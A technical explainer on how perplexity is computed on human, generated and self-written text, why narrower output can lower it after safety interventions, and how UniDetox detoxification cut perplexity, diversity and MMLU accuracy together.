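# Why perplexity can improve after a safety intervention, and what it hides

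## What does perplexity measure, and on whose text?

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers who change a model to make it safer usually report its perplexity before and after, to check that the change hasn't damaged its language ability, and they count a lower value as better. After some of these changes, perplexity falls even though the model's answers have become less varied or it gets fewer test questions right. This happens partly because of the formula, and partly because researchers compute perplexity on very different texts but call all the results perplexity.

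### From probabilities to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program chooses one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), illustrates the probabilities with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words: *all* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08.

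A program that always picks the most probable token writes generic, repetitive text. Sampling, or drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often produces odd ones, because the vocabulary holds tens of thousands of unlikely tokens whose probabilities add up. Most systems therefore sample from an altered distribution.

One common alteration is temperature. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the temperature $\tau$ divides the scores before they become probabilities:

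$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises *all* to 0.59 and lowers *that* to 0.02, and a temperature of 0.1 raises *all* to 0.95. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the example keeps *all*, *the* and *your*, which total 0.92, and drops *that*.

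Both settings change the generated text without changing the model. Perplexity on that text depends on them, so comparing it before and after a safety intervention means little if the settings also changed.

The probabilities come from training. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights over an enormous amount of text so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller body of chosen text. Post-training refers to everything after pretraining.

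### The formula

Take a text of $n$ tokens, and let $p_t$ be the probability that a model gives to the token in position $t$ once it has read all the tokens before it. The perplexity that the model gives the text is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = e^{(s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n)/n}, \qquad s_t = -\log p_t$$

To compute perplexity, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, average these values, and exponentiate the average. The negative logarithm, $s_t$ in the formula, is the token's surprise. It is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

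Suppose the text is "It rained all night", with each word as one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.25, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. Their surprises are 1.39, 2.30, 0.69 and 0.22, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.16. Perplexity is also the inverse of the geometric mean probability. The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, and the fourth root of 1/0.01 is also about 3.16. If the last word were "afternoon" instead, with a probability of 0.05, the perplexity would double to 6.32. The new sentence is just as good, but its last word is harder for the model to predict.

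Perplexity averages over tokens because any long text is improbable as a whole. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of *War and Peace*, which any model would assign a far smaller total probability than *The Little Prince* just because it is longer. According to the same textbook, a model has a perplexity of 1 if it predicts every token with certainty, an infinite perplexity if it gives any token in the text zero probability, and a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size if it spreads its probability evenly. A perplexity of 20 thus means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

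Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so it depends on how a model splits text into them. Perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable, even on the same text.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities from information theory connect perplexity to variety. The entropy of a distribution $P$ is its average surprise when $P$ itself produces the outcomes:

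$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$$

It is low when a few outcomes take most of the probability. In the four-word example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 takes the entropy from 1.21 to 0.93 to 0.19, or from an effective 3.4 choices to 2.5 to 1.2. (These figures use natural logarithms. With base 2 the unit is the bit, and the perplexity comes out the same.)

Cross-entropy is the average surprise when $P$ produces the outcomes and another distribution, $Q$, supplies the probabilities. It can never be lower than the entropy of $P$, and the excess is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far $Q$ is from $P$ that is zero only when the two are equal:

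$$H(P,Q) = -\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy per token, estimated by averaging over an actual text instead of summing over all possible texts.

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses a toy language with three words, *red*, *green* and *blue*. A model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 at every position. The model's entropy is 0.64, so its perplexity is about 1.89 on text it generates, which is mostly *red*. Suppose that people use the three words equally often. Their text has an entropy of 1.10, and the model's KL divergence from it is 0.51. The cross-entropy is the sum, 1.61, which gives a perplexity of 5. Giving the three words equal probabilities would do better, with a perplexity of 3. The same model therefore has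 a perplexity of 1.89 or 5, depending on who wrote the text. KL divergence also depends on direction, and is 0.46 when the model generates the text and people's word frequencies are used to predict it.

### Three measurements with one name

Perplexity was originally measured on held-out text, which people wrote and the model under test has not trained on. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) uses held-out perplexity on WikiText-2 to check how changing a model's internal activations affects its language. Every model in such a comparison scores the same text, so the entropy of the text is constant. If the models also share a tokenizer, any difference in their log perplexity is a difference in their KL divergence from human text, as Franca and Tong point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026). A low perplexity means that the model predicts that kind of human writing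 well, but it may not predict other kinds as well. The result is worthless if the test text has leaked into the training data.

Generated-text perplexity is measured on text written by the model under test, using probabilities from a separate, fixed model called the scorer. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, use LLaMA2-7B to score short continuations that other models wrote. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, explain that a separate scorer is needed because an intervention may have changed the model's own probabilities in unknown ways, which makes the model poorly suited to scoring its own output. A fixed scorer also splits every model's text into tokens by the same rules. But a low value means only that the text was predictable under the scorer's probabilities. Because the text now varies with the model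 under test, the score depends on both the entropy of that model's output and the model's distance from the scorer.

In self-perplexity, the model under test both writes and scores the text. The two distributions are the same, so the KL divergence is zero and only entropy remains. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that this holds for a single long text and not just on average. As the text grows, its log perplexity converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions the model sampled from while writing it. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that the statistics of the text stay the same throughout, which is false of language. This theorem doesn't need that assumption, but it does require the model to score with the distribution it sampled from. When researchers use nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 and score with the full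 distribution, log perplexity exceeds the entropy of the truncated distribution by up to 0.105 per token, a small error.

A low self-perplexity means that the model has few likely next tokens at each step of its own writing. Whether that is good depends on the task. For stories and other open-ended text, Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text under the same model, and that pushing it lower makes the text bland and repetitive.

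| Measurement | Who writes | Who scores | In symbols | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | People | Model under test | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}H(P,M)\right)$ | The model predicts human text well |
| Generated-text perplexity | Model under test | Fixed scorer | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}H(M,R)\right)$ | The scorer finds the output predictable |
| Self-perplexity | Model under test | Model under test | $\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}H(M)\right)$ | The model has few likely continuations |

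In the table, $P$ is the distribution of human text, $M$ is the distribution of the model under test with its sampling settings, $R$ is the scorer's distribution, and $n$ is the length of the text. Papers seldom report more than one of the three perplexities, but *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports both held-out perplexity and self-perplexity for the same models.

Perplexity can also be used to describe the training data rather than the finished model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) computes the perplexity of safety training examples under the model before training. A low value means the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) recommends a similar figure as a quick way to compare sets of training examples, but warns against treating it as a test of safety.

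### Safety interventions and the routine check

"Safety intervention" here covers four kinds of change to a model:

- Detoxification makes a model less likely to write insulting or hateful text.
- Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better to make the better kind more probable. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and DPO (direct preference optimization) are well-known methods.
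- Refusal training fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them.
- Activation steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector that stands for some trait.

Any of these interventions can damage a model's language, and a safety score will not reliably show it. A model that answers every request with gibberish can score well because it produces no insults. Automatic judges don't help much, because incoherent answers are unlike anything they were trained on. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) warns that their verdicts on such answers become unreliable. So researchers want a separate check on the language itself.

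Perplexity is easy to compute. It needs no human raters or labelled answers, since the text supplies the right answer at every position, and it takes only a single run of the model over the text. A group at IBM first used the term for language models in its work on speech recognition, and by 1994 a thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, called it the "standard yardstick". The alternative was to build the model into a complete speech recognizer and count the errors, which was slow and expensive. Jurafsky and Martin still recommend testing the whole system where possible, because an improvement in perplexity usually goes with an improvement on the task but does not guarantee one. Macocco and colleagues describe perplexity as one of two common "guardrail" metrics in studies of steering a model's output, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice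 exam in 57 subjects.

A guardrail of this kind is a sensible precaution against broken sentences, but it can miss mode collapse, in which a model's output concentrates on a few typical answers when many were available. (A mode is a peak of a probability distribution.) Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times for a short poem about the sea and gets near-copies of one fluent poem. Generated-text perplexity scores each copy separately, so the repetition doesn't worsen the score.

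## Why does less varied text score a lower perplexity?

A hundred copies of one sea poem get a better generated-text perplexity than a hundred different poems whenever the repeated poem is more predictable to the scorer than the different ones are on average. The formula for the score includes a term for the variety of the model's output, and a smaller term counts as an improvement.

### Two terms in one score

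Let $G$ be the distribution of texts that the model under test writes, sampling settings included, and let $R$ be the scorer's distribution. Cross-entropy is the sum of an entropy and a KL divergence, so for texts of $n$ tokens

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{generated}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\right]$$

For held-out perplexity, with $P$ for the distribution of human text, the identity becomes

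$$\log \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{held-out}} = \frac{1}{n}\left[H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,G)\right]$$

Here $H(P)$ is the same for every model, but the entropy in the first formula, $H(G)$, depends on the model under test. An intervention that makes the output less varied lowers $H(G)$, so the score falls unless the divergence rises by at least as much.

### A model with four outputs

Imagine a model that can give only four outputs, each a single token. People use the four with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the scorer has learned exactly these. Before a safety intervention the model matches them too. All three perplexities then come from the same sum:

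$$0.4(0.916) + 0.3(1.204) + 0.2(1.609) + 0.1(2.303) = 1.280, \qquad e^{1.280} = 3.60$$

The numbers in brackets are surprises, so 0.916 is $-\log 0.4$. After the intervention the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, with surprises of 0.357, 1.386, 3.219 and 4.605. For generated-text perplexity, the new probabilities weight the scorer's old surprises:

$$0.7(0.916) + 0.25(1.204) + 0.04(1.609) + 0.01(2.303) = 1.030, \qquad e^{1.030} = 2.80$$

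For self-perplexity, the new probabilities weight the new surprises:

$$0.7(0.357) + 0.25(1.386) + 0.04(3.219) + 0.01(4.605) = 0.771, \qquad e^{0.771} = 2.16$$

For held-out perplexity, people's probabilities weight the new surprises:

$$0.4(0.357) + 0.3(1.386) + 0.2(3.219) + 0.1(4.605) = 1.663, \qquad e^{1.663} = 5.27$$

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Generated-text perplexity | 3.60 | 2.80 |
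| Self-perplexity | 3.60 | 2.16 |
| Held-out perplexity | 3.60 | 5.27 |
| $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\Vert\,R)$ | 0 | 0.26 |

The divergence in the last row is the difference between the first two sums, 1.030 and 0.771. The entropy fell by 0.51 and the divergence rose by 0.26, so log generated-text perplexity fell by 0.25. A researcher who computed only that score would report a 22% improvement, even though the model had moved away from both the scorer and the people.

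### How much a loss of entropy is worth

*Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) states a rule that follows from the identity. If the divergence stays the same and the entropy falls by $d$ nats per token, generated-text perplexity is multiplied by $e^{-d}$. A drop of 0.1 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms) lowers the score by about 10%, and a drop of 0.69 halves it.

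In the four-output example, the loss of entropy alone would have lowered the perplexity from 3.60 to 2.16, but the divergence also grew, which brought the perplexity back up to 2.80. Milder narrowing can change the divergence much less. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) proves that among all distributions with a given entropy, the one with the smallest $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$ is the scorer's distribution at a lower temperature, applied to whole texts instead of token by token. In the example, a temperature of 0.9 removes 0.021 nats of entropy and adds only 0.001 nats of divergence. So when a model close to the scorer loses a little variety by favouring likely outputs, nearly all of the lost entropy can show up as a better score.

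Much of the evidence comes from diffusion language models, which start from fully masked or noisy text and fill in many positions at each step. Their held-out perplexity is hard to compute, so researchers usually report generated-text perplexity instead. Pynadath and colleagues show that small changes in temperature alter the ranking of three such models, with no obviously degenerate text at any setting.

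A programming fault provided a natural experiment. *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) investigated why some diffusion models seemed to write better than ordinary left-to-right models. The sampling code added a random number to each token's log probability and picked the token with the largest total. In theory that random number has no upper limit, but 32-bit arithmetic capped it at about 16.6. An unlikely token needs an unusually large random number to be picked, so the cap made the code pick likely tokens more often, much as a lower temperature does.

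With 32-bit numbers, perplexity was 31.24 and the entropy of the word counts within each text was 5.17. With 64-bit numbers, the same trained model had a perplexity of 126.11 and an entropy of 5.66. When the researchers kept 64 bits but restored the cap, the figures fell to 28.64 and 5.12. Left-to-right models scored a perplexity below 40, so the earlier claims of superiority had depended on the fault. At 50,000 sampling steps, the faulty code brought perplexity below 15, and one of the texts consisted largely of the word "lane".

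With these entropies, the $e^{-d}$ rule explains only part of the effect. A 0.49-nat drop in entropy would lower the perplexity from 126 to about 77, but it fell to 31. Word counts ignore word order, so the entropy of the full texts may have fallen much further. The divergence may also have fallen, because some of the tokens the cap suppressed were probably poor choices.

Deliberate filters have a similar effect. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a cutoff that removes low-probability tokens before sampling, and reports that generated-text perplexity drops to "suspiciously low values" as the cutoff rises.

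### The best possible score

No generator can beat one that always writes the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. Call that text $x^\star$. For any generator $G$,

$$H(G,R) = \sum_x G(x)\left[-\log R(x)\right] \;\ge\; -\log R(x^\star)$$

The sum is a weighted average of the surprises of individual texts, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. A generator that writes nothing but $x^\star$ reaches that minimum. (If texts differ in length, the same argument picks out the text with the lowest surprise per token.)

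A perfect copy of the scorer has a higher generated-text perplexity than a model that always gives the scorer's most likely text, $x^\star$. The copy's cross-entropy is $H(R)$, which averages over the less likely texts too, so it exceeds $-\log R(x^\star)$ unless the scorer gives every text it can write the same probability. In the four-output example, a model that always gives the first output has a generated-text perplexity of 1/0.4, or 2.5, while the perfect copy has 3.60. The collapsed model's held-out perplexity is infinite, because it gives zero probability to the other three outputs, which people also use.

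Franca and Tong, who give this proof, also trace the path between the two extremes. Take a generator that writes $x^\star$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise copies the scorer. Its cross-entropy is

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(R) + \alpha\left[-\log R(x^\star)\right]$$

which is a straight line sloping down from the perfect copy to complete collapse. Every step towards collapse improves the score, and there is no point along the way at which further loss of variety begins to hurt.

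The argument depends only on the score being an average over texts judged one at a time, so it also applies to other judges, including people. If raters see single texts and the researcher averages their ratings, a generator that repeats the best-rated text gets the highest possible average.

### Why the divergence term tolerates missing answers

The second term, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$, rises very little when a model stops giving whole kinds of answer, because the sum behind it weights each text by how often the model writes it. A text that the model never writes contributes zero, so missing texts affect the term only through the extra probability that goes to the rest. The term is large when the model writes texts to which the scorer assigns very low probability.

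Suppose the model keeps a set of texts with total probability $m$ under the scorer, drops everything else, and leaves the relative probabilities within the set unchanged. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$ is $\log(1/m)$. Dropping the third and fourth outputs in the example leaves $m = 0.7$ and a divergence of 0.36 nats. A model that drops 99% of the scorer's probability has a divergence of 4.6 nats per text, which is less than 0.005 nats per token if each text has a thousand tokens. The divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,G)$, is infinite if people write anything that the model never would.

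Strictly, the generated-text version carries a small penalty of $\log(1/m)$ for a dropped mode, though Franca and Tong say it carries none. In this construction, the entropy falls by the same amount whenever the surviving texts are, on average, as predictable as the full collection, so the score does not change.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Open CDLM* on collections of 512 passages from OpenWebText, a large set of web pages. With GPT-2 as the scorer, the full collection of 128-token passages had a perplexity of 25.96. Keeping 64 passages and copying each eight times gave 25.69, so removing seven-eighths of the texts barely changed the perplexity. When they chose 512 different passages from the quarter that GPT-2 predicted best, perplexity fell to 13.43. One well-chosen passage copied 512 times scored 2.46. In a similar test with 1,024-token passages, copying one passage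 lowered perplexity from 15.14 to 6.43, while the average entropy of the word counts within each text rose, because that measure doesn't account for copies.

Losing variety lowers the score only when the texts that remain are more predictable than those that disappear. A model that produced only the fourth output in the example would have a perplexity of 10. Lower temperatures and cutoffs on unlikely tokens favour predictable text, so they usually lower the score.

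### Why the most likely text is not the most human

Collapse towards likely text matters more because the most likely text can be far from the best written, as Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019. They had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web documents using several decoding methods, then computed the perplexity of the results under GPT-2 itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search keeps a number of the most probable partial texts at each step, here 16, and returns the most probable text it has found. HUSE combines human ratings with model probabilities into a score that is high when a classifier cannot easily distinguish the generated text from human text.

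| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |

When GPT-2 is the scorer, plain samples from GPT-2 have the worst perplexity in the table, even though they follow the scorer's distribution exactly. Greedy decoding, which always produces the same continuation from a given opening, has a perplexity of 1.50.

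Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it occurs, so a loop sustains itself and the text becomes steadily more predictable. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that a model tends to predict repeated words too often even before a loop forms. On human text, the model's top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was such a repeat 49% of the time.

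Human text seldom stays highly predictable for several words in a row. Holtzman and colleagues connected this to the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that speakers avoid stating the obvious, and conjectured that larger models trained the same way would not remove the gap between human and generated text.

Zhang and colleagues later asked 146 crowdworkers to rate 100 sentences of varying likelihood. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, which the researchers call the likelihood trap. For an opening about a company's phone menu, gibberish had a log probability of -229, a sensible continuation -86, and a continuation that repeated the opening -23. Ordinary sampling from an unaltered model seldom produces text likely enough to fall in the trap (fewer than 0.5% of samples), but decoding that seeks out likely text does.

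Some of the gap between likely and typical text would exist even if the model had no flaws. In the three-word language from the previous section, the model gives *red* a probability of 0.8 at every position. Its most likely hundred-word text is *red* repeated a hundred times, which has a perplexity of 1.25, but the chance of sampling that text is about two in ten billion. Nearly every sample contains around twenty words other than *red* and has a perplexity near 1.89, the exponential of the model's entropy.

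Building on this, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) hypothesized in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* that text seems human to readers when its total surprise is close to the entropy of natural language, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. They tested this on English stories and news summaries, with more than 3,000 annotated examples. Human texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around the model's entropy, while the worst-rated texts had far lower surprise. They call this evidence preliminary. If the hypothesis is right, it explains why Holtzman and colleagues advise matching the perplexity of human text instead of minimizing it.

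A model's most likely output can be a good one when a question has one right answer. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) searched for the most likely output of several models. When that output wasn't empty, it was often of high quality. For the base model LLaMA, most of the prompts that led to a non-empty output were factual questions with one answer. Open-ended prompts more often led to an empty output. The probability of a good answer to an open question is split among thousands of wordings, so one bad but simple output can be more likely than any of them.

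Recent models rarely fall into loops, but their text is still more predictable than people's. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) used the same model to score a human author's continuation of a story and the model's own, and found significantly lower uncertainty in the model's. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) measured average surprise 6.51% lower in generated texts than in the human ones, even though the generated texts used rarer words and had greater lexical diversity. An uncommon word can be easy to predict from the words before it, so text with a large vocabulary can still have low entropy.

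### When a fall is a real improvement

Switching GPT-2 from plain to nucleus sampling improved its text, cutting perplexity from 22.73 to 13.13 and raising HUSE from 0.67 to 0.97. Restricting sampling further, to the top 40 tokens at a temperature of 0.7, cut perplexity again, to 3.48, but lowered HUSE to 0.08.

Suppose instead that the four-output model gave each output a probability of 0.25 before the intervention and matched people exactly afterwards. Generated-text perplexity would fall from 4.52 to 3.60, or by about a fifth. The harmful intervention also lowered it by about a fifth, from 3.60 to 2.80. Held-out perplexity distinguishes the two cases because it falls from 4.00 to 3.60 here but rose from 3.60 to 5.27 after the harmful intervention.

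Generated-text perplexity alone does not show whether a model has moved closer to the scorer. If perplexity falls while the entropy of the output stays the same or rises, the identity implies that the model has moved closer. If both fall, the divergence may have gone either way, which is why Pynadath and colleagues compare models along curves of entropy and perplexity. A good perplexity does not even guarantee sentences, since Franca and Tong built samplers that score well with incoherent lists of words.

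Subtracting the entropy would isolate the divergence, but this requires measuring the entropy, which is nearly impossible for diffusion models. Franca and Tong point out that practically every text among 1,024 long samples is unique, so counting repeats reveals almost nothing about how many others the model could write. For a left-to-right model, log self-perplexity gives the entropy. In the four-output example, subtracting 0.771 from 1.030 gives the divergence of 0.26. This divergence is still $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)$, which can stay close to zero per token even in a model that has stopped giving most of the answers people would give.

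## What happened when models were detoxified on plausibility-filtered text?

UniDetox, a detoxification method, lowered perplexity, diversity and test accuracy together. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on a small set of texts that GPT-2 XL generated under two restrictions. The texts had to differ from what a hateful model would generate, and every token had to be fairly likely. The paper reports all three measurements for each model and tests enough variations of the method to weaken some explanations for the lost diversity.

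### How UniDetox writes its training text

Lu and colleagues first made a toxic copy of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, by fine-tuning it on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. The copy has the same vocabulary as the original, which serves as the base model.

The two models then write text together. At each position, every candidate token $x$ gets a score:

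$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$$

The score is positive when the base model assigns the token a higher probability than the toxic copy does. The program turns the scores into probabilities and samples from them, so the chance of selecting a token is proportional to the ratio $p_{\text{base}}(x)/p_{\text{toxic}}(x)$.

This is a form of contrastive decoding. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) used it to improve ordinary text by contrasting a large model with a small one whose faults they wanted to avoid. The method's weakness is that the ratio between a token's probabilities under the two models can be large even when both are tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the right continuation was the year 1961, but the token "NetMessage" got the highest score. Its probability was three in a billion under the large model and tens of thousands of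 times lower under the small one.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues added a plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose probability under the better model is below a set fraction $\alpha$ of the most likely token's. In UniDetox the better model is the base model, so a token survives only if

$$p_{\text{base}}(x) \ge \alpha \max_{x'} p_{\text{base}}(x')$$

The constraint also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give the rest of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and a worse token could score higher. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the constraint removes every token with less than a tenth of the top probability, which leaves only the correct one here. UniDetox uses the same value of $\alpha$.

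In an invented example, the text so far is "The new neighbours are" and the most likely next token has a probability of 0.30, so the filter removes every token with a probability below 0.03.

| Next token | Base | Toxic | Ratio | Survives the filter | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| quiet | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | Yes | 0.33 |
| loud | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | Yes | 0.16 |
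| disgusting | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.02 |
| Tuesday | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 20 | No | 0 |

Without the filter, *Tuesday* would be almost seven times as likely as *friendly*. The filter removes *Tuesday* and thousands of other tokens that share the remaining 36% of the base model's probability, including some that would have been good words.

The formula doesn't guarantee that the resulting text is less varied than ordinary samples from GPT-2 XL. Once the unlikely tokens are removed, a word's chance of being picked depends only on the ratio between its probabilities under the base model and the toxic copy. If the toxic copy gave the four remaining words their base probabilities, every ratio would be 1 and the program would pick *disgusting* as often as *friendly*. So the method reduces variety by removing unlikely tokens, but it can also increase variety by evening out the likely ones.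 Lu and colleagues don't report the perplexity or diversity of the text itself, so the net effect is unknown.

They sampled 640 texts of up to 256 tokens each, prompted only with an end-of-text marker. Many of the samples resemble news stories, and the most characteristic words include *mr*, *ms*, *said*, *police* and *senate*. Of the five published samples, one ends in a newsletter sign-up form and another immediately repeats a sentence about a soccer academy.

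### Fine-tuning on 640 texts

The last step is ordinary fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself and three base models with about seven billion parameters each (OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B) on the 640 texts. They used two learning rates, 0.00005 for 3,000 steps and 0.00001 for 5,000 steps. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

Each step used eight texts, so the 3,000 steps at the higher rate used 24,000 texts, or about 37 passes over the same 640. Training at the lower rate made about 62 passes. The set contains at most 163,840 tokens. Lu and colleagues picked the number of steps that gave GPT-2 XL the lowest toxicity on validation prompts and reused it for the other models.

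It may seem odd that prose about soccer and motorcycles should make a model less hateful. The explanation that Lu and colleagues offer is about the direction in which training moves the weights. Let $\tau$ be the change in the weights that the hate-speech training caused, $\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$. A first-order approximation gives

$$s(x) \approx -\tau^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

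The gradient on the right is the direction in which one step of training on $x$ would move the weights, so a text with a high score moves them against the hate-speech training. The derivation covers only the model that produced the text, and whether the text works on other models has to be tested. The derivation also applies only to small steps and places no limit on what else a model learns from 37 passes over 640 texts.

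### What fell, and by how much

For the tests, each model continued prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic statements about social groups. It wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. LLaMA2-7B computed the perplexity of the output. Dist-1 is the number of distinct words in the continuations relative to their length. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which the Detoxify classifier flagged at least one continuation.

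These are the results at the higher learning rate. The toxicity column covers the kinds of group that appeared in the hate-speech data.

| Model | Perplexity | Dist-1 | MMLU accuracy | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 17.30 → 10.62 | 0.25 → 0.17 | 34.4% → 30.2% | 0.78 → 0.28 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.69 → 7.85 | 0.26 → 0.14 | 39.3% → 34.0% | 0.60 → 0.33 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 8.56 → 7.70 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 41.7% → 36.3% | 0.58 → 0.29 |

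Detoxification also worked on statements about people with disabilities, which the hate-speech data left out. OPT's toxicity probability on those statements fell from 0.82 to 0.17.

Perplexity improved by 39%, 27% and 10%. Dist-1 fell by a third to almost a half. The accuracy losses are larger than they look, because MMLU questions have four options and guessing scores 25%. OPT lost 45% of its advantage over guessing, Falcon 37% and LLaMA2 33%. In their discussion of GPT-2 XL, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the higher learning rate "compromises diversity", but conclude that UniDetox maintains fluency with "only a minor impact" on diversity.

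The published samples, all continuations of a sentence about prejudice against bisexual people, illustrate the lower Dist-1. All five of GPT-2 XL's continuations began with "That is" or "This is" and read like news reports. All five of LLaMA2-7B's began with "and that's a", followed in three cases by "shame". Two of OPT's continuations, about a newly released study and a journal article, matched GPT-2 XL's word for word. Training on the same 640 texts might well explain the match, but so could an error in preparing the appendix.

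The best evidence that entropy fell comes from LLaMA2-7B, which was also the scorer. Before detoxification, the tested model differed from the scorer only in using nucleus sampling, which adds at most 0.105 nats of divergence per token. After detoxification, log perplexity fell by 0.106. Removing all of the divergence would not quite account for this, so some of the fall must have come from lower entropy. The margin is tiny, and the calculation assumes that the scorer saw the prompts and that the averaging method makes no difference. But fine-tuning on another model's text almost certainly increased the divergence, in which case entropy fell by more than log perplexity did.

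### A toxicity score that improves when variety falls

Some of the measured detoxification could be a side effect of the lost variety. Toxicity probability counts a prompt as toxic if any one of 25 continuations is toxic. Suppose 3% of a model's continuations are toxic. If the 25 are independent, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is

$$1 - 0.97^{25} = 0.53$$

Suppose the model repeats itself so much that 25 continuations are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The chance that at least one is toxic falls to $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or 0.26, even though 3% of continuations are still toxic. This drop is about as large as the improvement in LLaMA2-7B.

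This is only an illustration, and the real fall probably includes a true reduction in toxic text. But the other toxicity measure, the highest Detoxify score among the 25 continuations, has the same property. So do the results from a second classifier, Perspective API, because Lu and colleagues took the worst of 25 there too. The average toxicity of all continuations would separate the two effects, but they don't report it.

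### The methods that raised perplexity

Lu and colleagues compared UniDetox with several earlier methods. DExperts uses the contrast with a toxic model directly while the model writes, instead of training on the resulting text. LM-Steer shifts the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. On Falcon-7B, both made perplexity far worse:

| Falcon-7B | Perplexity | Dist-1 | MMLU accuracy | Toxicity probability |
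|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.69 | 0.26 | 39.3% | 0.60 |
| UniDetox, higher rate | 7.85 | 0.14 | 34.0% | 0.33 |
| DExperts | 28.71 | 0.29 | 37.9% | 0.30 |
| LM-Steer | 29.05 | 0.25 | 34.8% | 0.37 |

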